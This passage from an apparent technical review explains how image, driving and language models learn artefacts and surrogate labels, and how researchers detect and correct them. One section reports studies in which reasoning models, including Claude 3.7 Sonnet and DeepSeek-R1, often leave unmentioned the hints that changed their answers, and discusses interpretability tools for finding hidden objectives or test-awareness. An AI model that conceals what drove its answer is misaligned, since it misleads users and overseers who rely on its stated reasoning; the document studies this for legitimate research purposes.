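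Laterality markers and calibration patches are the easiest artefacts to identify because they are not part of the body, so they cannot be signs of disease. A pacemaker is harder to classify. Sourget and colleagues found that heatmaps for an enlarged heart sometimes highlighted a pacemaker. They regard it as a shortcut because a pacemaker doesn't cause an enlarged heart, or the reverse. However, heart disease can lead to both, so a pacemaker does carry some information about the patient's heart.

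In such cases researchers can compare matched patients, who are alike in every relevant way except the feature. For example, comparing stroke patients only with one another removes the link between the "PORTABLE" marker and pneumonia. Researchers have used matching to examine models that detect hip fractures. Matching can only account for recorded differences, so an unrecorded illness could still explain a remaining association.

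The most convincing evidence comes from new data in which the suspected feature and the disease are no longer correlated. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative X-rays. A hospital's markers and scanners would then not reveal the label, provided that the hospital handles both groups' X-rays the same way. Zech and colleagues did something similar by balancing a training set of existing X-rays, and the networks trained on it performed about equally well inside and outside the original hospitals.

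Testing a network on data from another ordinary hospital may not reveal that it relies on an artefact, because some artefacts are linked to a disease in every hospital. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, in which air around the lung makes it collapse, by inserting a tube into the chest. Zech and colleagues warn that a network might learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapsed lung. It could then do well at many hospitals but miss patients in an emergency department who do not yet have a tube. Researchers would have to test the network on X-rays taken before treatment to detect this failure.

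## Surrogate variables in inputs and in labels

A chest tube is a surrogate for a condition that a doctor has already diagnosed and begun to treat. An input can also be a surrogate for a protected attribute, such as race. The label can be a surrogate too, if developers train the model on something that is easier to record than the outcome they care about. Explanations can expose some surrogates in a model's inputs, but even a perfect explanation of the output does not show whether the label was a poor choice.

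### Asthma and deaths from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, made of readable rules, learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. Asthma was therefore a surrogate for the extra care, which was not among the inputs. A neural network was more accurate than the rules, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, and others like it, without anyone noticing.

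The pattern was real but dangerous to act on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 20% would die with ordinary treatment and 5% with intensive care. If every asthma patient in the data had intensive care, an accurate model would predict a 5% risk of death for them. A hospital that sent them home because of this prediction would raise their risk to 20% or more. Nobody could calculate that higher risk from the records, because they include no asthma patients who went without intensive care.

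Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the same pneumonia data. To produce an output, it adds a constant, one number for each feature and one for each of some pairs of features:

log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death. The training algorithm learns each fᵢ as a curve, which developers can plot to see how the feature changes the output. For a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, fᵢ has only two values. If a patient's other terms add up to −2.2, the predicted risk is 10%. An asthma term of −0.5 would lower the total to −2.7 and the risk to about 6%.

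The plot for asthma showed a lower risk, as the old rule had. A history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for a similar reason. These curves are the model itself, so they describe it correctly, whereas LIME's approximations may not. But they did not show why asthma lowered the predicted risk. Doctors noticed the problem because the curve contradicted what they knew, and they could explain it because they knew how hospitals treat asthma patients. They would not notice a surrogate whose curve slopes in the expected direction. In the invented hospital, for example, an antibiotic order would raise the predicted probability of pneumonia, as doctors would expect.

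### Hip fractures and hospital routines

An X-ray has no separate variable for the care a patient has received, so there is no curve to inspect. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) investigated whether a model could still pick up such information from the image in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture, and used a pre-trained network to convert each X-ray into a list of numbers. They then trained simple models on these numbers to predict fracture, five patient traits and 14 variables describing the hospital's procedures.

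The AUROC was 0.78 for fracture, 0.79 for whether the order was marked "priority", and 1.00 for the scanner model. (Cajas and colleagues later wrote that scanner identity predicted hip fracture perfectly, but the 1.00 was for recognising the scanner.) The hospital variables alone predicted fracture better than the film did, with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the film did not improve the prediction.

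Badgeley and colleagues then tested the fracture model on films where this extra information was less useful. They kept the 207 test films with a fracture and chose a similar number without one, either at random or from patients who resembled the fracture patients in some respects. The false alarm rates below come from the preprint, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018).

| How they chose the films without a fracture | AUROC | False alarms among these films |
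|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 34% |
| Matched on all patient variables, including recent falls and pain | 0.67 | 45% |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 63% |

The model detected 74% to 78% of the fractures in every test, because the fracture films were always the same. But the more closely the patients without fractures resembled those with them, the more often it wrongly reported a fracture. With full matching, it did no better than chance. A cautious developer might first try matching on age and sex alone, but the AUROC would have shown almost no sign of the problem.

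To check whether matching simply makes the task harder, Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on another group's model, trained in Adelaide, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. This suggests that a model that detects the fracture itself can still perform well after matching, although the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on. The Adelaide model also zoomed in on the hip joint and used much sharper images. The Mount Sinai model was trained on only 572 films with a fracture and used small, simplified images, so its failure shows what a weak model may rely on rather than what hip-fracture detectors usually do.

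Using surrogates can cause harm even when it makes the model more accurate. A doctor who knows a patient has fallen will already suspect a fracture. If the model's output is also higher because of signs of the fall in the film, the doctor counts the same evidence twice. To simulate this, Badgeley and colleagues combined the film model's output with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The difference is small, but a doctor cannot correct for it without knowing what the film model uses.

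### Race in medical images

A model can use race even when race is not an input, because other inputs, such as a postcode, can act as surrogates for it. Radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so they generally believed that X-rays contained no such surrogate. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, including those from hospitals that had supplied no training data. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

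They then looked for the surrogate. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65, so none of these could account for the networks' performance. However, when the networks were trained on films in which diseases were equally common in each group, the AUROC was only 0.75, which fits less well with that conclusion.

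Explanations did not help to locate the surrogate either. Covering the regions that heatmaps highlighted reduced the AUROC but left it at 0.67 or higher. In most cases, networks predicted race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole image. They could even predict it from X-rays filtered so heavily that radiologists could not recognise them as X-rays. As with the hospital's identity in Zech and colleagues' study, there is no single mark that could be covered to remove the information. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that removing race from medical images may be impossible.

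Researchers still disagree about where the information about race comes from. Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that pixel grey levels alone, without any anatomy, are enough to predict race, and that technical settings such as X-ray direction contribute a great deal. However, Gichoya and colleagues found that networks still recognised race when all the films came from one type of equipment or one hospital. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound videos, did poorly at other institutions, and seemed to rely on known confounders. *RadDiff* (2026) also attributes race prediction from chest X-rays largely to non-biological confounders.

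### Recognising race and using it

A network can learn to recognise race from a film, but this does not show that a diagnostic model uses race. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different results for different groups, but acknowledge that their study established no new disparities. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network for diagnosis, froze it, and trained only a final layer to read race from it. The AUROC was 0.64, far lower than for networks trained to recognise race from the start. At a second hospital, cropping the films to the lungs reduced the AUROC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis, but cropping made no difference at the first hospital.

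Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured recognition and use separately. A foundation model is a large network trained for general use, and its embedding of a film is a list of numbers on which developers can build a diagnostic classifier. For each patient attribute, Kim and colleagues used linear regression to find the part of the embedding that the attribute predicts. They subtracted that part, trained the classifier again, and measured how much its diagnostic AUROC fell:

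| Attribute | AUROC for recognising it from the embedding | Fall in diagnostic AUROC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to recognise than sex or race, but removing it had a much larger effect. The best predictor of the effect of removing an attribute was how strongly it was associated with the finding being diagnosed, such as fluid in the lungs.

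The small effect for race does not rule out that the original classifier used race. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after removing the race signal, so it could learn to rely on other features instead. The subtraction also removes only linear information, and a small neural network could still recognise race from what was left, with an AUROC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues therefore describe their measure as one of linear use only.

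They also compared diagnostic AUROC between four racial groups. The best and worst groups differed by 0.069 on average, and in the six models from which they removed the linear race signal, the gap barely changed (0.071 before, 0.070 after). *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that one of these models, CheXzero, missed disease more often in Black patients, with larger disparities than radiologists showed. A model can therefore serve groups unequally even when removing the linear race signal hardly affects its diagnoses.

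Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found that the inequality may lie in the decision threshold. If a model scores every film from one group 0.1 higher than comparable films from another, it still ranks films equally well within each group, so the AUROC is the same for both. But if both groups share a threshold, the group with higher scores gets more correct detections and more false alarms. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model's AUROC differed statistically significantly between racial groups. The false alarm rate did differ significantly in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 films without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6.

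These results are compatible with the gap of 0.069. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that chance alone makes the difference between the best and worst groups greater than zero, and in Kim and colleagues' study each group's average AUROC was between 0.752 and 0.767. The difference in false alarms also appeared when the image-processing network had random weights, so it does not depend on anything the network had learned about race. Differences in age, disease or the way staff take the X-rays may contribute. Sutariya and Petersen report that disparities tend to disappear once researchers adjust for such factors, but Lotfinia and colleagues, describing work by the same group, say only that adjustment reduced some of them.

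Even when race is a recorded input, its attribution score does not establish how the model uses it. A high score may mean only that the model is correcting another feature for race, as Haufe and colleagues warn, and a low score may mean that the attribution method credited a correlated feature instead. Removing race from the inputs removes its score but leaves its surrogates in place. Comparing error rates between groups is more informative if the labels are equally accurate for every group.

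### When the label is the surrogate

Many American health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care in the next. Race was not an input. The health system wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, and cost served as a surrogate for need. As a result, the algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*.

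For example, two patients have four conditions each. The health system spends 1,000 per condition on the first patient and 700 on the second, who has more trouble getting to a doctor. A perfect cost model predicts 4,000 for the first and 2,800 for the second. With a cut-off of 3,000, only the first patient enters the programme, and the second would need a fifth condition to qualify.

A faithful explanation attributes 1,000 to each of the first patient's conditions and 700 to each of the second's. This explanation is correct, because these are the true contributions to cost, and a cost model should depend on illness and past spending. The mistake was to choose cost as the label. Need and access to care both affect cost, so a low cost can mean good health or poor access. If the label were the number of conditions, both patients would get an output of 4 and the same decision.

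Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the algorithm's output with other measures of health. The algorithm was fair as a predictor of cost, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But at the 97th percentile of scores, above which the system automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. They then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients near the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

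Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions instead of cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubled. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of label was responsible for the disparity. The number of recorded conditions is itself an imperfect surrogate for need, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record. People with poor access to care may therefore be sicker than their records suggest. The researchers also compared laboratory results and other measurements, such as blood pressure, which were consistent with the other findings.

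Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, argue that distributing scarce medical resources fairly requires explainable algorithms, partly to avoid bias. They describe explainability as being able to know how and why an algorithm produced its output. The cost algorithm could have fully met that standard and still passed over patients who needed help. An explanation would also have to cover the developers' reasons for choosing the label, which lie outside the model.

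Comparing error rates between groups can fail in the same way. The algorithm would have passed an audit that judged it by how well it predicted cost. In the X-ray studies, Kim and colleagues took their labels from a program that reads radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlooked a disease more often in one group, a model could learn to overlook it too, and the comparison would count those outputs as correct. Auditors can detect this only with a second measurement that does not depend on the label, such as a CT scan of the same patients.

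## Artefacts in driving, science and language models

A model that drives a car partly determines what its cameras will show a second later, unlike a model that reads X-rays, which has no influence on the next X-ray it receives. An artefact that causes no errors on recorded data can therefore make a driving model fail as soon as it takes control.

### The brake light

In imitation learning, developers record an expert and train a model to output the expert's action for each situation. For a car, the input is a camera image and the label is what the human driver did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two such models. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the recorded driving well, but only the second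 can drive. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, the driver brakes for ten seconds, and the brake light comes on one image after the driver presses the pedal. The light is on in 99 of the 100 braking images. The rule "brake if the light is on" fails only in the first, when the driver reacted to a pedestrian. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. Once a model that has learned the rule is driving, the light depends on the model's own earlier actions. If the model isn't braking, the light stays off, so the model never starts to brake. Researchers call this the latching problem.

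The brake light is an illustration, and de Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on simpler tasks: MountainCar, in which a simulated car has to get up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and three Atari video games. They added the expert's previous action to the input, in the games as a small number on the screen. Models with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match models without it, or never matched them. In Pong, however, they were better at predicting the expert's actions on held-out data.

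De Haan and colleagues also report another group's results from a realistic driving simulator. A model given the car's past positions predicted the human driver's actions better than one without them, but it drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation).

Switching the light on and off would directly show that the expert ignores it, but nobody can put a human driver into every dangerous situation that a half-trained model might reach. De Haan and colleagues therefore also developed a method that intervenes by letting the model act. Each of n features may or may not cause the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. They train one network with randomly chosen features switched off, so that it learns a way of acting for every graph. The method then picks a graph, runs the network with only that graph's features, and records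 the total reward. A linear regression of reward on the included features determines which graphs to try next.

In an invented example, a car can use two features, the pedestrian and the light. The reward is 10 for using the pedestrian alone, 4 for using both, and 0 for using the light alone or neither. Including the pedestrian raises the average reward from 0 to 7, so its weight is +7. Including the light lowers the average from 5 to 2, so its weight is −3. The program therefore keeps the pedestrian and drops the light.

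In MountainCar and Hopper, this method found the correct causes within tens of attempts. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. In two of the three games, it did as well as a comparable model that was never given the number. The method requires a reward, separate features and a setting where it can fail safely. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's features together, the reward fell from −137 to −145. They had not yet tested the method on realistic driving.

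### Driving models that write down their reasoning

Later driving models have a similar problem with the car's own speed and recent motion. In recorded traffic, a car usually continues what it was doing, so a model can score well without using the camera data. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls causal confusion a persistent challenge in imitation learning. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes it to networks that merge the car's motion with the camera data too early, which lets the planner ignore the scene.

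Some developers hoped to solve this with vision-language models, which process images and text and can write out their reasoning before choosing an action. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, fine-tuned five such models on accident videos. One version of each model first wrote a counterfactual statement about what would have prevented the accident, and the other did not. Each then chose to stop, slow down or keep going. Oh and Lee removed the object that caused the accident from the frames before the collision, or an irrelevant object, or part of the background, and counted how often the decision changed. The table gives the results for two of the models:

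| What the researchers removed | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, without and with counterfactual reasoning | InternVL2-2B, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the accident | 45.7%, 52.4% | 40.8%, 45.1% |
| Irrelevant object | 45.7%, 54.6% | 36.7%, 40.4% |
| Background | 45.8%, 51.9% | 38.5%, 41.6% |

People changed their decisions mainly when the cause of the accident was removed. Most of the models showed no such difference, with or without the written reasoning. Removing a piece of background changed nearly half of Qwen's decisions, so some of the changes probably came from unstable outputs or the unfamiliar look of the edited images. Either way, the results give no sign that the model's decisions depended specifically on the cause.

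The written reasoning made the models more cautious. On videos without any accident, Qwen wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 25% of cases without counterfactual reasoning and 69% with it. In a separate test on ordinary driving data, a model trained with such reasoning moved sideways by at least 30 cm in 3.1% of its planned paths, compared with 8.9% for a model trained without it. Oh and Lee point out that most recorded paths in these data are straight, so caution alone can reduce the average error, which can be mistaken for better reasoning.

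In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested causal understanding and driving separately. For each traffic scene, they sorted the visible objects into those that influence the car now, those that soon could, and distractors. A green light influences the car, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb could influence it by stepping out, and a parked van is usually a distractor. They asked 13 models 7,285 questions about such scenes. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. The models' accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with the error in their planned paths (r = −0.1). A sample of 13 models is too small to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result gives no reason to take good driving as evidence of causal understanding.

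### False findings in science

Scientists often train a model so they can study the rule it learns, and an artefact in that rule can become a false finding. In *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry* (2019), McCloskey, Taly and colleagues tested networks on data where they knew the correct rule. They chose which fragments would make a molecule bind to a protein, labelled molecules accordingly, and trained neural networks on them. Even networks that classified all the held-out molecules correctly had learned spurious correlations. Integrated gradients showed this by attributing predictions to atoms outside the chosen fragments, and the researchers used these attributions to design molecules that the networks misclassified. With real data, a chemist might have reported the wrong binding mechanism and designed drugs around a fragment that only occurs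 alongside the right one.

In wildlife research, the background is a common artefact. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that passing animals trigger. Models recognised animals well at the locations they were trained on and poorly at new ones. A fixed camera always photographs the same scene, so a model can learn which species is common there. Testing at new locations exposed this problem, whereas LIME exposed the reliance on snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' deliberately biased wolf classifier. An ecologist who used that classifier to count wolves would have got higher counts when it snowed, even if the number of wolves had not changed.

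### Cues in text

Text has artefacts too. One task for language models is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If the sentence pairs labelled "follows" usually share most of their words, a model can do well by measuring word overlap, but it will then wrongly label "the judge thanked the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer thanked the judge". If the correct answer in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest, a model can choose by length. Pathak and colleagues list other examples, such as judging a message's sentiment from its emojis and punctuation, or answering a question about a picture from the question's wording alone.

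Attribution methods that score individual words are poorly suited to finding cues like length and overlap, which are properties of the whole text. A developer who suspects such a cue can test for it directly by padding a wrong answer with empty phrases or swapping the subject and object of a sentence.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Editing the text is harder when many words carry the cue, as names, pronouns and turns of phrase can carry gender in a biography. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, edited the model instead. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Testing on similar biographies could not have shown whether the classifier used profession or gender.

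They first used sparse autoencoders to find internal features in the underlying language model, Pythia-70M. They then estimated each feature's effect on the output:

IE = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

Here m is a measure of the output for the text x, and a is the feature's activation. The formula compares the output with the feature switched off and the output as it was. Because calculating this exactly for every feature would take too long, the researchers approximated it with a version of integrated gradients. This gave them 67 influential features. They looked at the texts that activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They switched these 55 off and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

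| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly recognised gender. After the edit, its output matched gender little more often than chance, and retraining brought it close to a classifier trained on balanced data. Because the researchers switched features off and measured the result, this is direct evidence that the features influenced the output. The researchers had to decide for themselves that gender was the wrong cue, since the data could not show this, and they could do so because the features were readable. When they tried the same procedure with individual neurons,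 they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

The example is small, with two professions and a language model far smaller than current ones. The autoencoders also did not capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and some information about gender could remain there. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with more specialised autoencoders and reports a further 1.7% increase in accuracy for profession.

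### Hints that models do not mention

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. If these steps described what determined the answer, researchers could read them instead of searching for internal features. To test whether they do, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint has very probably influenced the answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

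In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested how often two models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by kind of hint and was only 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which suggest an answer for the model to agree with.

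The percentages depend partly on who or what decides whether a hint has been mentioned. Young reports that three automatic ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. The final answers may instead leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

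*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for words is misleading because a model may mention a hint that had no influence. This is a reasonable objection to treating the rates as a measure of honesty, since a hint might lead a model to consider an argument that then determines the answer. The omission is still serious for someone looking for artefacts, because the hint is what they need to find.

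The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models given ordinary questions sometimes justify answers that come from a systematic bias they do not mention, or use clearly illogical steps to simplify a problem. Reasoning models did this too, but less often than other models.

A different test changes the reasoning instead of the question. If the answer depends on the written steps, replacing them should change it. Chembu and colleagues tried this with driving models in one traffic scene, inserting reasoning that called for mutually incompatible manoeuvres. Alpamayo 1.5 planned the same path every time, and so did OpenREAD as long as it had the camera images. One scene is not enough to establish how common this is, but the result shows that a driving model can produce reasoning that has no influence on the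 path it plans.

### Descriptions of a model's internal state

If the model's own account is unreliable, researchers could have a second system describe what is happening inside it. Anthropic researchers introduced such a method, natural language autoencoders, in 2026. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h from a single layer and describes it in English. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to recover the vector. The developers train both to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h, and measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

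FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For three Claude models, the score was about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score cannot show that a description is a correct explanation. They imagine a description with two parts. One lists apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and the other interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The list may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. The interpretation raises the score only if its wording brings the reconstruction closer to h. A false claim about what the state does, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, could therefore score as well as a true one.

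In a contrasting experiment, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature for Texas appeared to lead to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, this intervention could have exposed it.

The autoencoders' developers used an intervention, in addition to the score, to test a description. The description indicated that the model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse" in the description, computed how this altered the reconstructed vector, and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. They recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and looking for recurring themes instead of trusting individual claims.

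Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a state to be causally connected to the output, but argue that independent checks are hardest to find where people most want the method, such as finding out whether a model has a hidden objective or has noticed that it is being tested. An edit can show that some state differs between tests and ordinary use, but that state might only track how artificial the prompt looks, rather than being a belief about being tested.

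The argument about the score is convincing, but it is conceptual and does not show how often descriptions are wrong about what a state does. The method can still be useful. In one trial, an automated auditor that used these descriptions found the cause of bad behaviour planted in a model, without seeing the training data.

A chain of thought, like the description of an activation, is text that a system has learned to produce, and training can reward it whether or not it is true. Suppose the invented hospital's model writes that it diagnosed pneumonia because of an opacity in the left lung. It could have learned to justify the diagnosis this way from radiologists' reports, even if its output depends on the word "PORTABLE". The sentence is easier to understand than a heatmap that highlights the lung, but it is no better as evidence. In both cases, the developer has to remove the marker, leave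 the lung as it is, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

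## Correcting a model that relies on an artefact

If removing the marker changes the diagnosis, the developer needs to repair the model. Retraining it on the same films would probably produce the same shortcut. Pahde and colleagues describe the repair as a four-step cycle: find the artefact, build a representation of it inside the network, revise the model, and evaluate it again.

The most obvious correction is to cover the artefact in every image and retrain the model. Covering it deletes medical information when the artefact lies on top of tissue that the model needs, and is impossible when the artefact is a change in colour or brightness that affects the whole image. Researchers have therefore developed methods that change how a model uses its images or add new images to the training data.

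### Penalising reliance on marked pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask a person to mark the regions of each training image that should not matter. They then add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = −Σₙₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙᵢ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the usual prediction error, where yₙₖ is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model assigns to that class. In the second term, Aₙᵢ is 1 if someone marked pixel i of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the term grows when the output is sensitive to marked pixels. The third term discourages large weights θ. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

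Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of training images correctly but only 55% of test images. With the penalty, its test accuracy matched the 96% that the same network reached on ordinary digits.

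Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by accuracy on validation images, but if those images contain the same artefact, this favours values that let the model rely on it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. If λ₁ is much too large, the model ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

The penalty reduces gradients in the marked region, but a gradient can be zero even where a feature has had a large effect on the output, so the model can still use that region. A clean gradient heatmap after this training is weak evidence that the model ignores the artefact, because the penalty directly suppresses those gradients. A better check is to add the artefact to test images and count how many outputs change.

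### Changing a direction inside the network

Pixel masks do not help with an artefact that has no location, such as extra brightness. A concept activation vector can still represent it as a direction v among the activations of one layer. P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation), which Anders and colleagues introduced in 2022, inserts a step after that layer that gives every image the same amount of the artefact:

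a′ = a + (v · z − v · a) v

Here a is the vector of the image's activations, v has length 1, and z is the average activation vector of images without the artefact. Suppose one unit in the invented hospital's network responds to the "PORTABLE" marker and another to lung opacity, so v = (1, 0). If the first unit averages 0 on films without the marker, a film's activations of (4, 5) become (0, 5), and the later layers can no longer detect the marker. In its original form, P-ClArC requires no further training.

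Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, leave the activations alone and retrain the layers after them. Their method, RR-ClArC (right reason class artifact compensation), adds this penalty to the prediction error:

L_RR = (∇f(a) · v)²

If the output rises by 2 for each unit of marker activation and by 1 for each unit of opacity activation, the penalty is 2² = 4. The penalty falls to zero when the marker activation no longer affects the output. The earlier layers have to stay fixed, or the marker's direction could move away from v. Developers can also apply the penalty to one class only, for example when a photo classifier wrongly treats a collar as a sign that somebody isn't blond but needs the collar to recognise a suit.

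Both methods depend on finding the right direction. To check the directions, Dreyer and colleagues added artefacts to images and measured how the activations changed. In one network, directions based on covariance, such as Pattern-CAVs, had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change, where 1 is perfect agreement. Directions from linear classifiers and regressions were below 0.6.

### Adding relabelled counterfactual images

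Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes the training data instead. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the procedure:

1. A program makes a small, realistic change to a training image so that the model's output switches to the other class.
2. A teacher, who may be a human expert, compares the two images and decides whether the class has really changed.
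3. If it has not, the program adds the changed image to the training data with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the model and, if necessary, repeats the process.

If a film shows both pneumonia and the marker, the program might switch the model's output to "no pneumonia" by erasing the marker. The lungs still show pneumonia, so the new film is added to the training data as a case of pneumonia without a marker, a combination that was rare. If the program had erased the opacity instead, the teacher would have agreed with the new output, and the film would not have been added.

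Feedback accuracy is the share of changed images for which the teacher agrees with the model. Developers can use it to decide when to stop, without having to know which images contain an artefact.

The method depends on both the teacher and the image generator. When Bender and colleagues used a teacher that answered at random, the model's performance dropped to chance, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having more images. They also compared four generators on three data sets. Their own, SCE, raised average accuracy on all three data sets, while each of the others left it unchanged or reduced it on at least one.

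### Methods that use only group labels

Two widely used methods require group labels rather than explanations. Each image's group label gives its class and whether the artefact is present.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the error of the group where the model does worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss in group g)

Suppose a class has 392 common training images with an average loss of 0.1 and 8 rare ones with an average loss of 2.0. The average over the class is only 0.14, so ordinary training does little to change the model, while Group DRO reduces the loss of the worst group, here 2.0. A large network could reduce that loss by memorising the eight images, so developers combine Group DRO with a strong penalty on large weights.

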